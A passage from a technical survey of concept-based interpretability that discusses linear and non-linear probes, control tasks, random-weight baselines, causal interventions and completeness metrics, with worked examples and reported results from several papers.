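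Bai and colleagues prefer separate scores because they agree better with the human labels. The fragility of joint scores is a better reason. Agreement with labels is not a good reason if the aim is to find out what the network uses, because a correct joint score could be negative for black wings on a black-winged bird, and recall would count this as a mistake.

In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) argue that the main flaw of probes and CAVs is that they score concepts separately. Their method, ICON, divides the variation in a layer's activations among all the concepts and the outcome, and reports how much remains unexplained. When concepts overlap, ICON assigns the variation they share to the one that contributes most, so it doesn't produce large scores that cancel each other out.

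The paper tested ICON on artificial images with controlled causes. Some of the concepts tested had no effect on the images but correlated with real causes. As this correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that a linear probe assigned to these irrelevant concepts grew 8 to 12 times, while the importance ICON assigned grew at most 1.2 times. Another test used a skin cancer classifier whose training images contained no microscope lenses. When lenses appeared mostly in the melanoma images of the audit data, the probe assigned the lens up to 12% of the total importance, compared with less than 1% for ICON in the last two layers.

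This is good evidence that correlations in the example images can create false influence. A CG map also learns from examples, so it could pick up the same correlations, but Rane and colleagues didn't include CG in their comparison. For linear probes, *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that concepts remained identifiable up to a correlation of about 0.5 between pairs in the training data. ICON is linear, and in hidden layers it measures how much of the activations a concept explains rather than how the output responds, so it doesn't replace CG either.

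### Does a detector's gradient show how the concept changes?

CG assumes that a concept changes along the gradient of the map that detects it. This can fail even if the map is perfect. In the earlier example with stripes and brightness, the best detector was $h_1 - h_2$, and stripes had no effect on a zebra score that depended only on the second activation. CG is nevertheless

$$\frac{(1, -1) \cdot (0, 1)}{2} = -0.5.$$

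Curving the map doesn't solve this, since a curved detector also has reason to cancel distractors.

Recent work on language models suggests that the problem is common. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models, using each direction both to detect the concept and to steer the model by adding it to the activations. The best direction for detection differed from the best one for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Steering worked better with directions closer to the difference of averages, the pattern-CAV. These were linear directions, but CG uses the detector's gradient in the same role.

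One can check the gradient directly by comparing it with a measured effect. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) does this for a robot model in a simulator. A probe predicts a physical quantity, such as the distance between a mug and its plate, and the researchers trace its gradient back through the part of the model that chooses the robot's movements. They also shift the activations slightly in 32 directions, run the simulator and estimate a second gradient from the measured changes in distance. The two gradients were nearly parallel, with a median cosine similarity of 0.98 to 1.00. Unlike recall on bird labels, this test measures influence itself, but it is an easier case than CG's because the distance results from the robot's movements, whereas stripes are a property of the input.

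Others use the gradient of a curved map to change a network's behaviour. *WAQS* (2026) fits a quadratic probe to a language model's activations,

$$g(h) = h^\top W h + w \cdot h + b, \qquad \nabla g(h) = 2Wh + w,$$

with a symmetric matrix $W$. The map for the four animals has this form. Linear steering adds the same vector every time, while this method recomputes the gradient for each new word or word fragment and pushes the activations along it. If the text changes as intended, that is evidence that the model responds to the direction.

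Many researchers still prefer one fixed direction. Gupta and Narayanan describe adversarial TCAV, an alternative to CG that nudges activation vectors away from the boundary so that linear classifiers can separate them. *RAPTOR* (2026) keeps its probes linear for steering, since a non-linear probe may predict better but doesn't provide a single vector to reuse. According to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), steering with a fixed vector will probably fail at a layer where a non-linear probe does much better than the model's own linear readout, even though the layer contains the information.

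## Does the map read the concept from the network or learn it anew?

Suppose a layer only shuffled the pixels of every picture in the same way. A flexible enough concept map could undo the shuffle, run its own stripe detector and predict "striped" with high accuracy. The accuracy alone would not show that the explained network had done nothing towards recognising stripes.

This is the main objection to non-linear concept maps. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, put it generally: if the activations preserve the input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training examples can learn any task from them. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, express the same point in terms of information. The network computes $h$ from the input $x$ alone, so for any concept $c$,

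$$I(c; h) \leq I(c; x).$$

A layer's activations contain as much information about the concept as the input does if different inputs always have different activation vectors, which Pimentel and colleagues consider a mild assumption for language models. A perfect map would then predict the concept equally well from every such layer, even in an untrained network.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, because it gives the best estimate of the information in $h$. They see no difference between learning a task and finding it in the activations. That is right if the question is how much information the activations contain, but *Pareto Probing* (2020) points out that under this approach, accuracy alone reflects only the input. People who fit concept maps usually want to know whether the network has made a concept easier to read,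 and that depends on how complex the map has to be.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang's check is to train the same kind of probe on labels that are random. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018 that gives each word a vector depending on its sentence. The real task was to predict a word's part of speech from 45 tags. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary got a random tag and kept it wherever it appeared, so a probe could succeed only by recognising words and memorising their tags. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

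| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one, so its high accuracy is little evidence of how ELMo represents parts of speech. The network also often mislabelled singular proper nouns ending in "-s" as plural, such as "Systems" in a company name. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it detected signs of "plural" and "proper noun" separately and combined them itself.

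A suitable control for the bird network would be an invented attribute, assigned yes or no at random for each species. Even a linear map might predict it well from the last layer if the species' average activations form a simplex. If a map predicts the invented attribute as well as it predicts "black wings", its accuracy for black wings may come entirely from recognising species.

A control has to test for the specific shortcut a probe might be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether inserting an activation vector from a model's written reasoning into another run will produce the right answer. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a vector's position. One control gives all vectors at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles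 the real labels within each position. All 50 probes in the main results beat the second control, so they detected more than position.

Random labels test whether a map can memorise, which is only part of the objection. The map that unshuffles pixels would pass, because "striped" follows a general rule and random labels don't. A sound probe can also fail the test. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the language model got 74.5% of random tags right, which made it look like the least selective probe, although other tests suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain the information needed for a control task. Activations that identify a word contain what is needed to look up its random tag.

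### Untrained networks

Another check is to fit the same kind of map to a network with the same design but random weights. If the map is just as accurate there, its accuracy is not evidence that training the explained network contributed anything.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) kept ELMo's trained word vectors but randomised all the layers above them. A probe on the first of these layers got 95.7% of parts of speech right, compared with 97.8% in the trained model and 91.3% with the word vectors alone. Training the layers therefore added only about two percentage points. Random layers help because they mix in information about neighbouring words, which the probe can learn to use.

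A weaker version replaces the activations themselves with random numbers. According to *What are They Thinking?* (2026), a sharp drop in accuracy indicates that the probe depends on information in the activations. Such a drop rules out a probe that ignores its input, but the probe that unshuffles pixels would show the same drop.

A post-hoc concept bottleneck model projects a trained network's activations onto concept directions and predicts the output from these projections. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found that learned directions gave only marginally better task accuracy than the same number of random ones. Adding more random directions also made the original activations easier to reconstruct from the projections. The final classifier can therefore do the task using information in the activations, regardless of which concepts the directions are named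 after.

### Smaller maps and shorter codes

Limiting the map's size is the most direct way to keep it from learning the concept anew. Hewitt and Liang found that small hidden layers, fewer training examples and penalties on large weights could all improve selectivity. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular method at the time, did not consistently improve it. But a strictly limited map can miss real structure. In a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the simplest map got 89.0% right and one with a hidden layer got 92.3%.

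Voita and Titov avoid choosing a limit by measuring accuracy and effort together. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activation vectors, but only Alice has the concept labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends a first batch uncompressed, and both train the same map on it. This map predicts the next batch, so she only sends enough information to correct its predictions. They then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process. A label to which the map gave probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to send, and the total number of bits is the description length.

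For a worked example, take 1,000 yes-or-no labels sent in batches of 10, 90 and 900. Suppose the first 10 labels are enough to train a map that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, and the first 100 raise this to 0.99. The total is

$$10 + 90 \times 0.152 + 900 \times 0.0145 \approx 37 \text{ bits}.$$

If the map instead learns nothing from the first 10 labels, the second batch takes 90 bits and the total is 113. Both maps end up equally accurate, but the second concept is harder to learn.

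On ELMo's word vectors, a large probe predicted 96.3% of random tags correctly but only 93.7% of real part-of-speech tags, so accuracy was misleading. Description length was shorter for the real tags, at 173,000 bits compared with 302,000 for the random ones. Eight of the ten probe designs tested were more accurate on the random tags, but none had a shorter description length for them.

Voita and Titov also used a second code that includes the length of the map's weights and removes units that add more length than they save. Of the 1,000 units in each hidden layer, it kept 33 to 75 for parts of speech and 137 to 481 for random tags. The two codes gave similar results, which suggests that a simple relationship between activations and labels lets a map be both small and learnable from few labels. However, the relationship between the input and the labels may already be simple. The average brightness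 of a picture has a short description in terms of raw pixels, so a short description in terms of activations doesn't show that the network computed it.

### Linear maps have the same problem

Using only linear maps doesn't avoid the objection, as Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) show in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* Each unit in an untrained layer responds to the input in a random, non-linear way. With enough such units, a weighted sum of their activations can approximate almost any smooth function of the input. A linear map can therefore read a concept from a wide random layer, because the layer's random units already provide the necessary non-linearity.

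They work with images generated from known numbers, called factors, such as an object's position. Forward $R^2$ is the share of variance in the factors that a linear map can predict from the activations, which is what a linear probe normally measures. They add three tests of how much of the layer relates to those factors.

The first is reverse predictivity, which predicts the activations from the factors. If $\hat h$ is the best linear prediction and $\bar h$ the average activation vector,

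$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}.$$

Suppose two units store two factors exactly, and 98 other units vary equally strongly for unrelated reasons. Forward $R^2$ is 1, but reverse $R^2$ is only 0.02. Two factors can explain at most the variance along two directions, so Kutluozen and colleagues also divide the reverse $R^2$ by a ceiling. This ceiling is the share of variance in the leading principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most), with one component per factor.

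Spectral concentration uses only those leading components. It rescales them to equal variance and measures how much of their variation the factors predict. The third test is to train a linear map on images in one visual style and apply it to images in another style with the same factors.

In a simulation, they turned two factors into 256 random wave-like inputs and passed these through a small non-linear network. Some networks kept their random weights, while others learned to report the two factors. The random networks reached a forward $R^2$ near 1 at a width of about 100 units. With 1,024 units, the results were:

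| Network | Forward $R^2$ | Reverse $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 1.00 | about 0.2 |

Weight decay penalizes large weights. Reading a factor from a direction with little variance takes large weights, so the penalty probably pushes the factors into directions with more variance. Spectral concentration separated the networks less clearly at this width. It was 0.71 for random weights and close to 1 for the trained networks.

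### Six vision transformers

Kutluozen and colleagues then tested six trained image networks on SVG-World, which consists of computer-drawn scenes with four people and two animals. The same layouts come in an underwater style and a Western style. The factors are the twelve coordinates of the figures' positions. In the table, the first number is for the trained network and the second is for the same design with random weights. The last column is the correlation between predicted and true positions in the other style.

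| Network | Forward $R^2$ | Reverse $R^2$ | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration | New style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.26 / 0.02 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3, base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| DINOv2 | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.03 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.26 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
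| DeiT | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.23 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |

Positions accounted for a share of the variance about seven to eleven times as large in the trained networks as in the random ones, so training clearly added something. But most of the variance came from other things, even where a linear map was highly accurate. The larger DINOv3 networks gave better readings than the small one, although positions accounted for a smaller share of their variance. CLIP's random version transferred to the new style almost as well as the trained one, so the transfer test shows little for that network.

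A random network can also have a higher reverse $R^2$ than a trained one. On dSprites, the trained DINOv3 had a forward $R^2$ of 0.42 and a reverse $R^2$ of 0.09, while the random version had 0.16 and 0.61. Most of the random network's variance lay in a few directions, and the factors explained most of that variance. Kutluozen and colleagues explain that on such simple pictures, a random network that stays close to its input can score highly without having learned anything.

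A low score doesn't show that the network hasn't encoded a factor, because, as Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge, a factor encoded faithfully on a curved surface also scores low. Suppose two units encode an angle $\theta$, spread evenly over a full turn, as $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. The activations contain only the angle, and a non-linear map can recover it exactly. Yet the best linear prediction of the activations from $\theta$ explains only $3/\pi^2$ of their variance, or about 30%. These tests can show that a linear reading accounts for little of a layer's activations, but they can't show whether a non-linear map reads the concept from the layer or computes it itself.

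### Which maps survive a change of coordinates?

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, try to derive the right family of maps from a principle. They prove that if two networks always produce the same output scores, and neither network's last hidden layer has redundant dimensions, then those layers differ only by an affine change of coordinates, $h' = Ah + t$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix and $t$ a fixed shift. Since a choice of coordinates that doesn't affect the output shouldn't affect whether a concept seems present, they require that for every map in the family, the family also contains a map that gives the same answers in the new coordinates.

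Linear and quadratic maps both meet this requirement. The quadratic stripe detector for the four animals was $(2h_1 - 1)(2h_2 - 1)$. Changing the coordinates to $u = h_1 + h_2$ and $v = h_1 - h_2$ turns it into $(u - 1)^2 - v^2$, which is still quadratic. A family that allows products of different activations but no squares fails the requirement, because it contains the first formula but not the second. A Gaussian kernel of fixed width also fails when the space is stretched.

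Lee and Kondor prove that, among families of functions that form a finite-dimensional linear space, the only ones that qualify are the polynomials up to some fixed degree and the family containing only the zero function. A linear space contains the sum of any two of its members. The mapping networks described earlier don't meet this condition, so the theorem doesn't show that they depend on coordinates. A network with ten hidden units can absorb an affine change of coordinates into its first layer of weights. It falls outside the theorem only because the sum of two such networks can require twenty hidden units.

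The experiments confirm what each degree can fit. On a pattern like that of the four animals, hidden in 64 dimensions, linear maps were right 50% of the time and quadratic maps 100%. For labels that alternate around a circle, Lee and Kondor needed degree $N$ to fit $2N$ points, and degree $N - 1$ did no better than chance. A high enough degree can fit any finite pattern, so the principle doesn't limit how much a map can compute, and someone still has to choose the degree.

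A full quadratic map is often too large. A compact version multiplies two weighted sums and adds linear terms, so for 1,000 activations it has about 3,000 adjustable numbers instead of half a million. One test used this version to detect whether a subject and a verb agree in number, based on the scores of linear probes on each word in small language models. It ranked a matching pair above a mismatched one 90% to 96% of the time, compared with 73% to 76% for a linear map.

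Lee and Kondor's experiment illustrates the objection well. They took the subject and the verb from different sentences to rule out other clues, so the language model never processed the two words together and can't have encoded whether they agree. It encoded whether each word was singular or plural, and the quadratic map computed the agreement.

The theorem about coordinates also applies only to the last hidden layer. Lee and Kondor say that middle layers may have other symmetries, which could justify other families.

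### Causal tests with an unrestricted map

Interventions test what the network does with a concept, but an unrestricted map can make them uninformative too, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*.

The test checks whether a network follows a proposed algorithm, such as "first decide whether the animal is striped, then use that to name it". An invertible map $\phi$ converts the activation vector into new coordinates, some of which stand for "striped". The researcher runs two inputs, copies the "striped" coordinates from one to the other, converts back with $\phi^{-1}$, and runs the rest of the network. The intervention succeeds if the output matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap. Training adjusts $\phi$ to make as many of these interventions succeed as possible.

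Sutter and colleagues prove that for any network and any algorithm that solves the same task, some $\phi$ makes every such intervention succeed. Their main assumptions are that the activations in every layer identify the input and that some activation vector in each layer leads to each possible output. The reason is similar to that for ordinary probes. Because the activations identify the input, the inverse map $\phi^{-1}$ can determine which two inputs the mixed coordinates came from, compute the algorithm's answer, and return an activation vector that produces it. The map then runs the algorithm, and the network only converts the returned vector into an output.

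They also found such maps by training. In one task, a network must decide whether two pairs of vectors match, meaning that the vectors are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. In a small network trained on this task, linear maps succeeded less often in the third layer than in the first. Earlier researchers had taken this drop as a clue to where the network computes the comparison. Non-linear maps almost always succeeded in all layers, and they succeeded over 80% of the time in a network with random weights.

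The result was even clearer for language models that had to complete sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to". Non-linear maps achieved perfect scores on models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. Linear maps approached a perfect score only as the largest model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues say this intuitively favours linear maps, but they can't justify the intuition formally. They call the problem a dilemma because a linear map may miss what the network encodes, while an unrestricted one can find anything, whether or not the network encodes it.

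This objection applies to these experiments because training rewarded $\phi$ directly for producing the desired outputs, but it does not apply to every intervention. Esser and colleagues trained their invertible network on pairs of images without running the rest of the explained network, and de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite chose neurons by how they responded to a concept. Their maps could not learn which activations would produce a given answer, so a successful intervention is better evidence about the network.

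### Comparing with the raw input

A researcher can reduce the risk of crediting the network with a concept the map learned by choosing the family of maps before seeing the results and reporting several sizes. If a linear map, a quadratic one and a network with ten hidden units give nearly the same accuracy, the choice of map hardly matters. If accuracy rises steadily with size, the map may be learning the concept itself. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to expect a linear encoding, and otherwise see no alternative to weighing accuracy against complexity.

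Using few labels also makes it harder for the map to learn the concept from scratch. The 100 labelled sprites that Kazhdan and colleagues used would probably not be enough to teach a flexible model to recognise shapes from pixels. One can measure how hard a concept is to learn from pixels by training a model on the raw input with the same labels. If the map on the activations does better than this model, the explained network has made the concept easier to read.

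Pimentel and colleagues make a similar comparison for language. Their baseline uses each word without its sentence, so the gain over it is the information that the language model's vectors add. For parts of speech, the language model BERT beat the baseline in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, it beat the baseline in all eleven, but by at most 12%. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, found that choosing probes by this gain is equivalent in theory to choosing them by selectivity on control tasks, and that the two methods largely agree in practice.

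For images, the trained mapping networks of de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite usually did better than networks trained on the drawings. But for SVG-World, Kutluozen and colleagues fitted a linear map to the raw pixels of shrunken images and got a forward $R^2$ of 0.995, higher than for any of the six transformers. The pixels also reached 42% of their ceiling for reverse predictivity, compared with 26% to 38% for the transformers. Training made positions much easier to read than in a random network, but they were easier still to read from the pixels. Kutluozen and colleagues don't report how well the pixel map transfers to the other style, where it would be most likely to fail.

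The baseline has to be fair. A badly designed model makes any network look good by comparison, while a strong model with unlimited labels will eventually learn the concept from the input. A random-weight copy of the explained network is a useful second baseline because it has the same architecture and the same map can be applied to it.

Testing the map on new kinds of input also helps. When Sutter and colleagues tested their language-model maps on names that had not appeared in training, the interventions mostly failed, which suggests that the maps had memorised the names. For birds, a similar test would fit the map for "black wings" on 150 species and test it on the other 50. A map that detects wing colour should still work on the new species, while one that had only memorised which species have black wings would have little basis for its predictions.

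## How is the explanatory power of a concept map tested?

Even a map that reads a concept from the activations without memorising anything may describe something the network never uses. Suppose a network tells zebras from horses only by the mane, which stands up in zebras and hangs down in horses. Its activations also encode stripes, and in the test pictures every zebra is striped and no horse is. The two concepts then score as follows:

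| Measure | Stripes | Upright mane |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the concept map on new pictures | 100% | 100% |
| Fidelity of a substitute that predicts "zebra" from the concept alone | 100% | 100% |
| Completeness (share of the network's accuracy above chance that the concept recovers) | 1 | 1 |
| Share of "zebra" outputs for which human labels include the concept | 100% | 100% |
| Share of outputs that change when only the concept changes | 0% | 100% |

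Stripes predict everything the network does on these pictures, but they would not predict what it does on a picture of a striped horse. Fidelity and completeness measure only the prediction on these pictures.

### Fidelity

High fidelity can mean only that both models are accurate, as CME's results on birds showed. If the network and its substitute are each right on 90% of inputs, they agree on at least 80%, however differently they work.

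A more demanding test counts only the inputs that the network gets wrong. If the network and the substitute both label a tern as a gull, their agreement can't be explained by both having learned to classify birds correctly, though it could be explained by a misleading photograph.

### Completeness

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, ask how much of a network's accuracy survives if only the concepts get through. Their concepts are directions that an algorithm finds without labels, and the concept scores $c$ record how closely each part of an input's activations lines up with each direction. A learned recovery map $r$ turns the scores back into an activation vector, and the rest of the network, $f_2$, continues from there. Completeness is

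$$\eta = \frac{A_c - A_0}{A_f - A_0},$$

where $A_f$ is the network's accuracy, $A_0$ is the accuracy of random guessing, and $A_c$ is the best accuracy that $f_2(r(c))$ reaches with any $r$. If the network scores 0.90, chance is 0.10 and the best prediction through the concepts scores 0.70, completeness is $0.60/0.80 = 0.75$.

The score applies to a set of concepts, which matters when they work only in combination. Suppose the output is "yes" when exactly one of two independent, equally common concepts is present. Each concept alone has a completeness of 0, but the two together have a completeness of 1. Yeh and colleagues divide the credit with a method they call ConceptSHAP, which averages the completeness a concept adds over every possible order of adding the concepts. In this example, each concept gets 0.5.

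Both accuracies in the formula are measured against the true labels, not the network's outputs. In the worked case, the network and the prediction through the concepts could agree on 60% to 80% of inputs. Completeness also doesn't require the network to use the concept. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) shows that for one yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no output, the main term of the score depends only on how often each output occurs with each value of the concept. If a network outputs "zebra" for 90% of striped pictures and 20% of plain ones, and both kinds are equally common, that term is 0.85 regardless of which features the network uses.

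The recovery map is a bigger risk. Yeh and colleagues used a two-layer neural network with 500 hidden units, so the test of the concepts itself depends on a learned non-linear map. In the four-animal example, a yes-or-no answer for "striped" lets $r$ get two animals right, which is a completeness of $(0.5 - 0.25)/(1 - 0.25) = 0.33$. The leaky score from earlier was 0.9 for tigers, 0.7 for zebras, 0.3 for cows and 0.1 for lions. If it replaces the yes-or-no answer, a linear $r$ places these values along a straight line in the activation space, in the order tiger, zebra, cow, lion. The tiger is at (0, 0) and the zebra is in the opposite corner at (1, 1), so a line that gets both right has crossed both class boundaries, $h_1 = 0.5$ and $h_2 = 0.5$, and can't cross either one again to reach the cow or the lion. For the same reason, a line that gets the cow and the lion right misses the tiger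 and the zebra. A linear $r$ therefore gets at most two animals right, and completeness is still 0.33. A flexible $r$ can send each value to the right animal's activation vector, which raises completeness to 1 even though the concept is still just "striped".

Yeh and colleagues see an advantage in sending the result through $f_2$, because the score then takes the network's own weights into account. This is only a weak constraint, since $r$ needs to produce just one activation vector per class that $f_2$ classifies correctly. Real concept scores also allow a lot of leakage, since ten concepts in a layer with 49 image positions give $r$ 490 input numbers. De Santis and colleagues cite a study of bottleneck models in which random words worked about as well as real concepts. A sensible control is therefore to compute completeness for the same number of random directions with the same kind of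 $r$, and to report results for a linear $r$ as well.

For a network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, four discovered concepts reached a completeness of 0.97. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a single number, the network's own score, is enough to recover a two-way output. (The four ConceptSHAP scores add up to only 0.90, although by definition they should add up to the completeness.)

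Yeh and colleagues also added phrases typical of each concept to the end of test reviews. Phrases for the first concept, such as "wasting my time", lowered the average score from 0.516 to 0.103. Phrases for the second, a milder kind of negativity, lowered it only to 0.364, yet the second concept had the larger ConceptSHAP score (0.306 compared with 0.280). They suspect that the second concept helps with weakly negative reviews. A concept's share of completeness is therefore a poor guide to how much adding the concept changes the output.

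### Completeness from the network's weights

Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, compute completeness without a recovery map. They work in the last hidden layer, where the score for a class is $w \cdot h + b$, and they let a concept be a whole subspace, such as a plane, instead of a single direction. To find these subspaces, MCD groups activation vectors that are combinations of a few others in the same group, and keeps the main directions of each group. Completeness is then the share of the squared weight vector that the subspaces cover:

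$$\eta = 1 - \frac{\lVert w_\perp \rVert^2}{\lVert w \rVert^2},$$

where $w_\perp$ is the part of $w$ at right angles to all the concepts. If $w = (2, 1, 2)$ and the concepts cover the first two units, then $w_\perp = (0, 0, 2)$ and $\eta = 1 - 4/9 \approx 0.56$.

MCD also splits the class score into one contribution per concept and a remainder, which add up exactly to the score. They would also add up for randomly chosen subspaces, so the exact sum isn't evidence that the concepts are the right ones.

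On ten ImageNet classes, MCD needed an average of 4.8 concepts to reach a completeness of 0.5 in a ResNet-50, while principal component analysis needed 146.7 single directions. The MCD explanation, which Vielhaben and colleagues call more concise, has fewer concepts because each one is a much larger subspace, with 44 dimensions on average. Together these subspaces have about 210 dimensions, more than the 147 that principal component analysis used. MCD did find relevant parts of the space, since a random subspace with 210 of the layer's 2,048 dimensions would have an expected completeness of only about 0.10.

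With five concepts for the class "beach wagon", completeness was 0.89 in one ResNet-50 and 0.49 in another with the same design but a newer training procedure. Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that the second network has a richer feature space. But the formula doesn't account for how much the activations vary, so a large weight on a direction in which all pictures are nearly the same counts as unexplained, even though it hardly affects which picture scores higher.

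### What people recognise

MCD's developers didn't measure whether people could understand its concepts. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues tested this in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* and proposed a successor, HU-MCD. It cuts each picture into segments with the Segment Anything Model, which outlines objects and their parts. It then groups the segments by their activations in the network being explained and builds subspaces as MCD does. According to the paper's 2025 supplement, HU-MCD found 11 to 20 groups per class, with a completeness of 0.65 to 0.79.

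In an online study, 41 participants saw a picture with one region highlighted and five groups of example pictures, one group per concept. They had to choose the group the region belonged to and mark which concepts they could recognise. The study also included ACE, an older method that clusters image segments.

| Method | Correct choices | Concepts marked as recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70.2% | 67.1% |
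| ACE | 42.9% | 45.7% |
| MCD | 31.2% | 50.3% |

Someone picking a group at random would be right 20% of the time. MCD did badly partly because its concepts for a class looked alike, so people could recognise each one but not tell them apart.

This is good evidence that people find HU-MCD's concepts coherent, but it isn't evidence about the network, because participants never had to predict what the network would do. Some of the advantage may also come from the outlines, which follow the edges of objects in HU-MCD and are blocky in MCD. Segments also suit some concepts better than others. *ConceptScope* (2025), which presents a competing method, criticises HU-MCD for struggling with colours and textures, although it finds things like "airplane tail" and "sky".

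For a user study, Yeh and colleagues generated pictures with up to 15 shapes, only five of which determined the correct output, so they knew which shapes the discovered concepts should show. They then asked people to name the shape that each concept showed. People found all five relevant shapes with the completeness-based method and three with ACE, though only eight people tested each method.

Studies can also measure whether an explanation helps people make decisions. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), participants correctly distinguished two species of sparrow 73% of the time on their own and 82% of the time when they saw only the model's predicted species. Concepts therefore add to the benefit of the prediction only if they raise accuracy above 82%, and a study that compares explanations only with no help can't show whether they do.

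### When the labels give away the species

Several experiments described earlier, including those that measured correlations for TCAR and recall for Concept Gradient, tested an explanation by its agreement with human labels. The labels for the bird photographs were often majority labels, which are the same for every photograph of a species.

The 112 voted labels almost determine a bird's species. Kazhdan and colleagues identified 96.4% of birds from them with a logistic regression. Saralajew and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on the original labels, which describe what a worker saw in each photograph, and the best one identified only 37.5%. The attributes were the same, so the difference comes from the voting.

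Conversely, a model that recognises the species can fill in all 112 labels. A model that reported exactly what the workers saw would match only about 82% of these labels, or 84% where the workers were most certain. A concept accuracy of 95% on these birds therefore suggests that the model uses the species to fill in what the image doesn't show. Agreement between an explanation and the voted labels likewise partly measures how well the network recognises species.

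The original labels are also imperfect. A single worker labelled each photograph, and some workers described the tail when only the head was visible. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37.5% as a rough reference for honest concept predictions, not a ceiling. When they restricted a model to small patches of the photograph, the accuracy of a classifier predicting species from the model's concept scores fell from 72% to 43%, close to that reference.

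The effect of wrong labels fits this account. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that corrupting 30% of the labels lowered accuracy by 51% on the birds but only 9.4% on a dataset of other animals. If the labels act as a code for the species, random errors would disrupt that code. But bird species are probably also harder to tell apart, which could explain part of the difference.

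One remedy is to check which part of the image a concept map relies on. The bird dataset marks the position of each body part, and *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses these positions to score whether a concept's evidence is in the right place. A more direct check is to cover the body part and see whether the concept's score changes. Saralajew and colleagues did this with a concept embedding model, a type of bottleneck model that represents each concept by a vector, and found that its concept scores barely changed.

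### Removing concepts

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, brought several discovery methods and their tests into one framework. In their account, every method approximates a table of activation vectors $A$ by a product,

$$A \approx U V^\top,$$

where the columns of $V$ are concept directions and each row of $U$ says how much of each concept one input contains. The methods differ in the constraints they put on $U$ and $V$. Clustering allows one concept per input, for instance, and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows several but only positive amounts.

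This makes the methods comparable. In a ResNet-50, principal component analysis had the lowest reconstruction error (0.54, compared with 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for clustering), but its concepts changed the most when Fel and colleagues used different subsets of the pictures. They prefer NMF as a compromise. They also point out that a concept can help reconstruct activations without affecting the output, as grass might in photographs of St Bernards.

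Three metrics measure that second property by removing or adding concepts. C-Deletion sets the concept amounts in $U$ to zero one at a time, starting with the concept ranked most important, and records the network's score after each step. The score falls quickly if the ranking is good. C-Insertion starts with all concepts removed and adds them back. C-μFidelity removes random groups of concepts and checks whether the score falls in line with their stated importance.

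In the last hidden layer, concepts have a best possible ranking because the class score is a sum of one contribution per concept, plus a constant. If the contributions are 3, 2 and 1, removing them in that order takes the sum from 6 to 3, 1 and 0, and no other order makes it fall faster. Fel and colleagues prove that four standard importance methods always find this order. A perfect result in this layer therefore follows from arithmetic and doesn't show whether the concepts have the right names. Their framework also needs a direction for each concept, which a curved map doesn't supply. A curved map must either be invertible or be paired with a learned recovery map, as Yeh and colleagues do.

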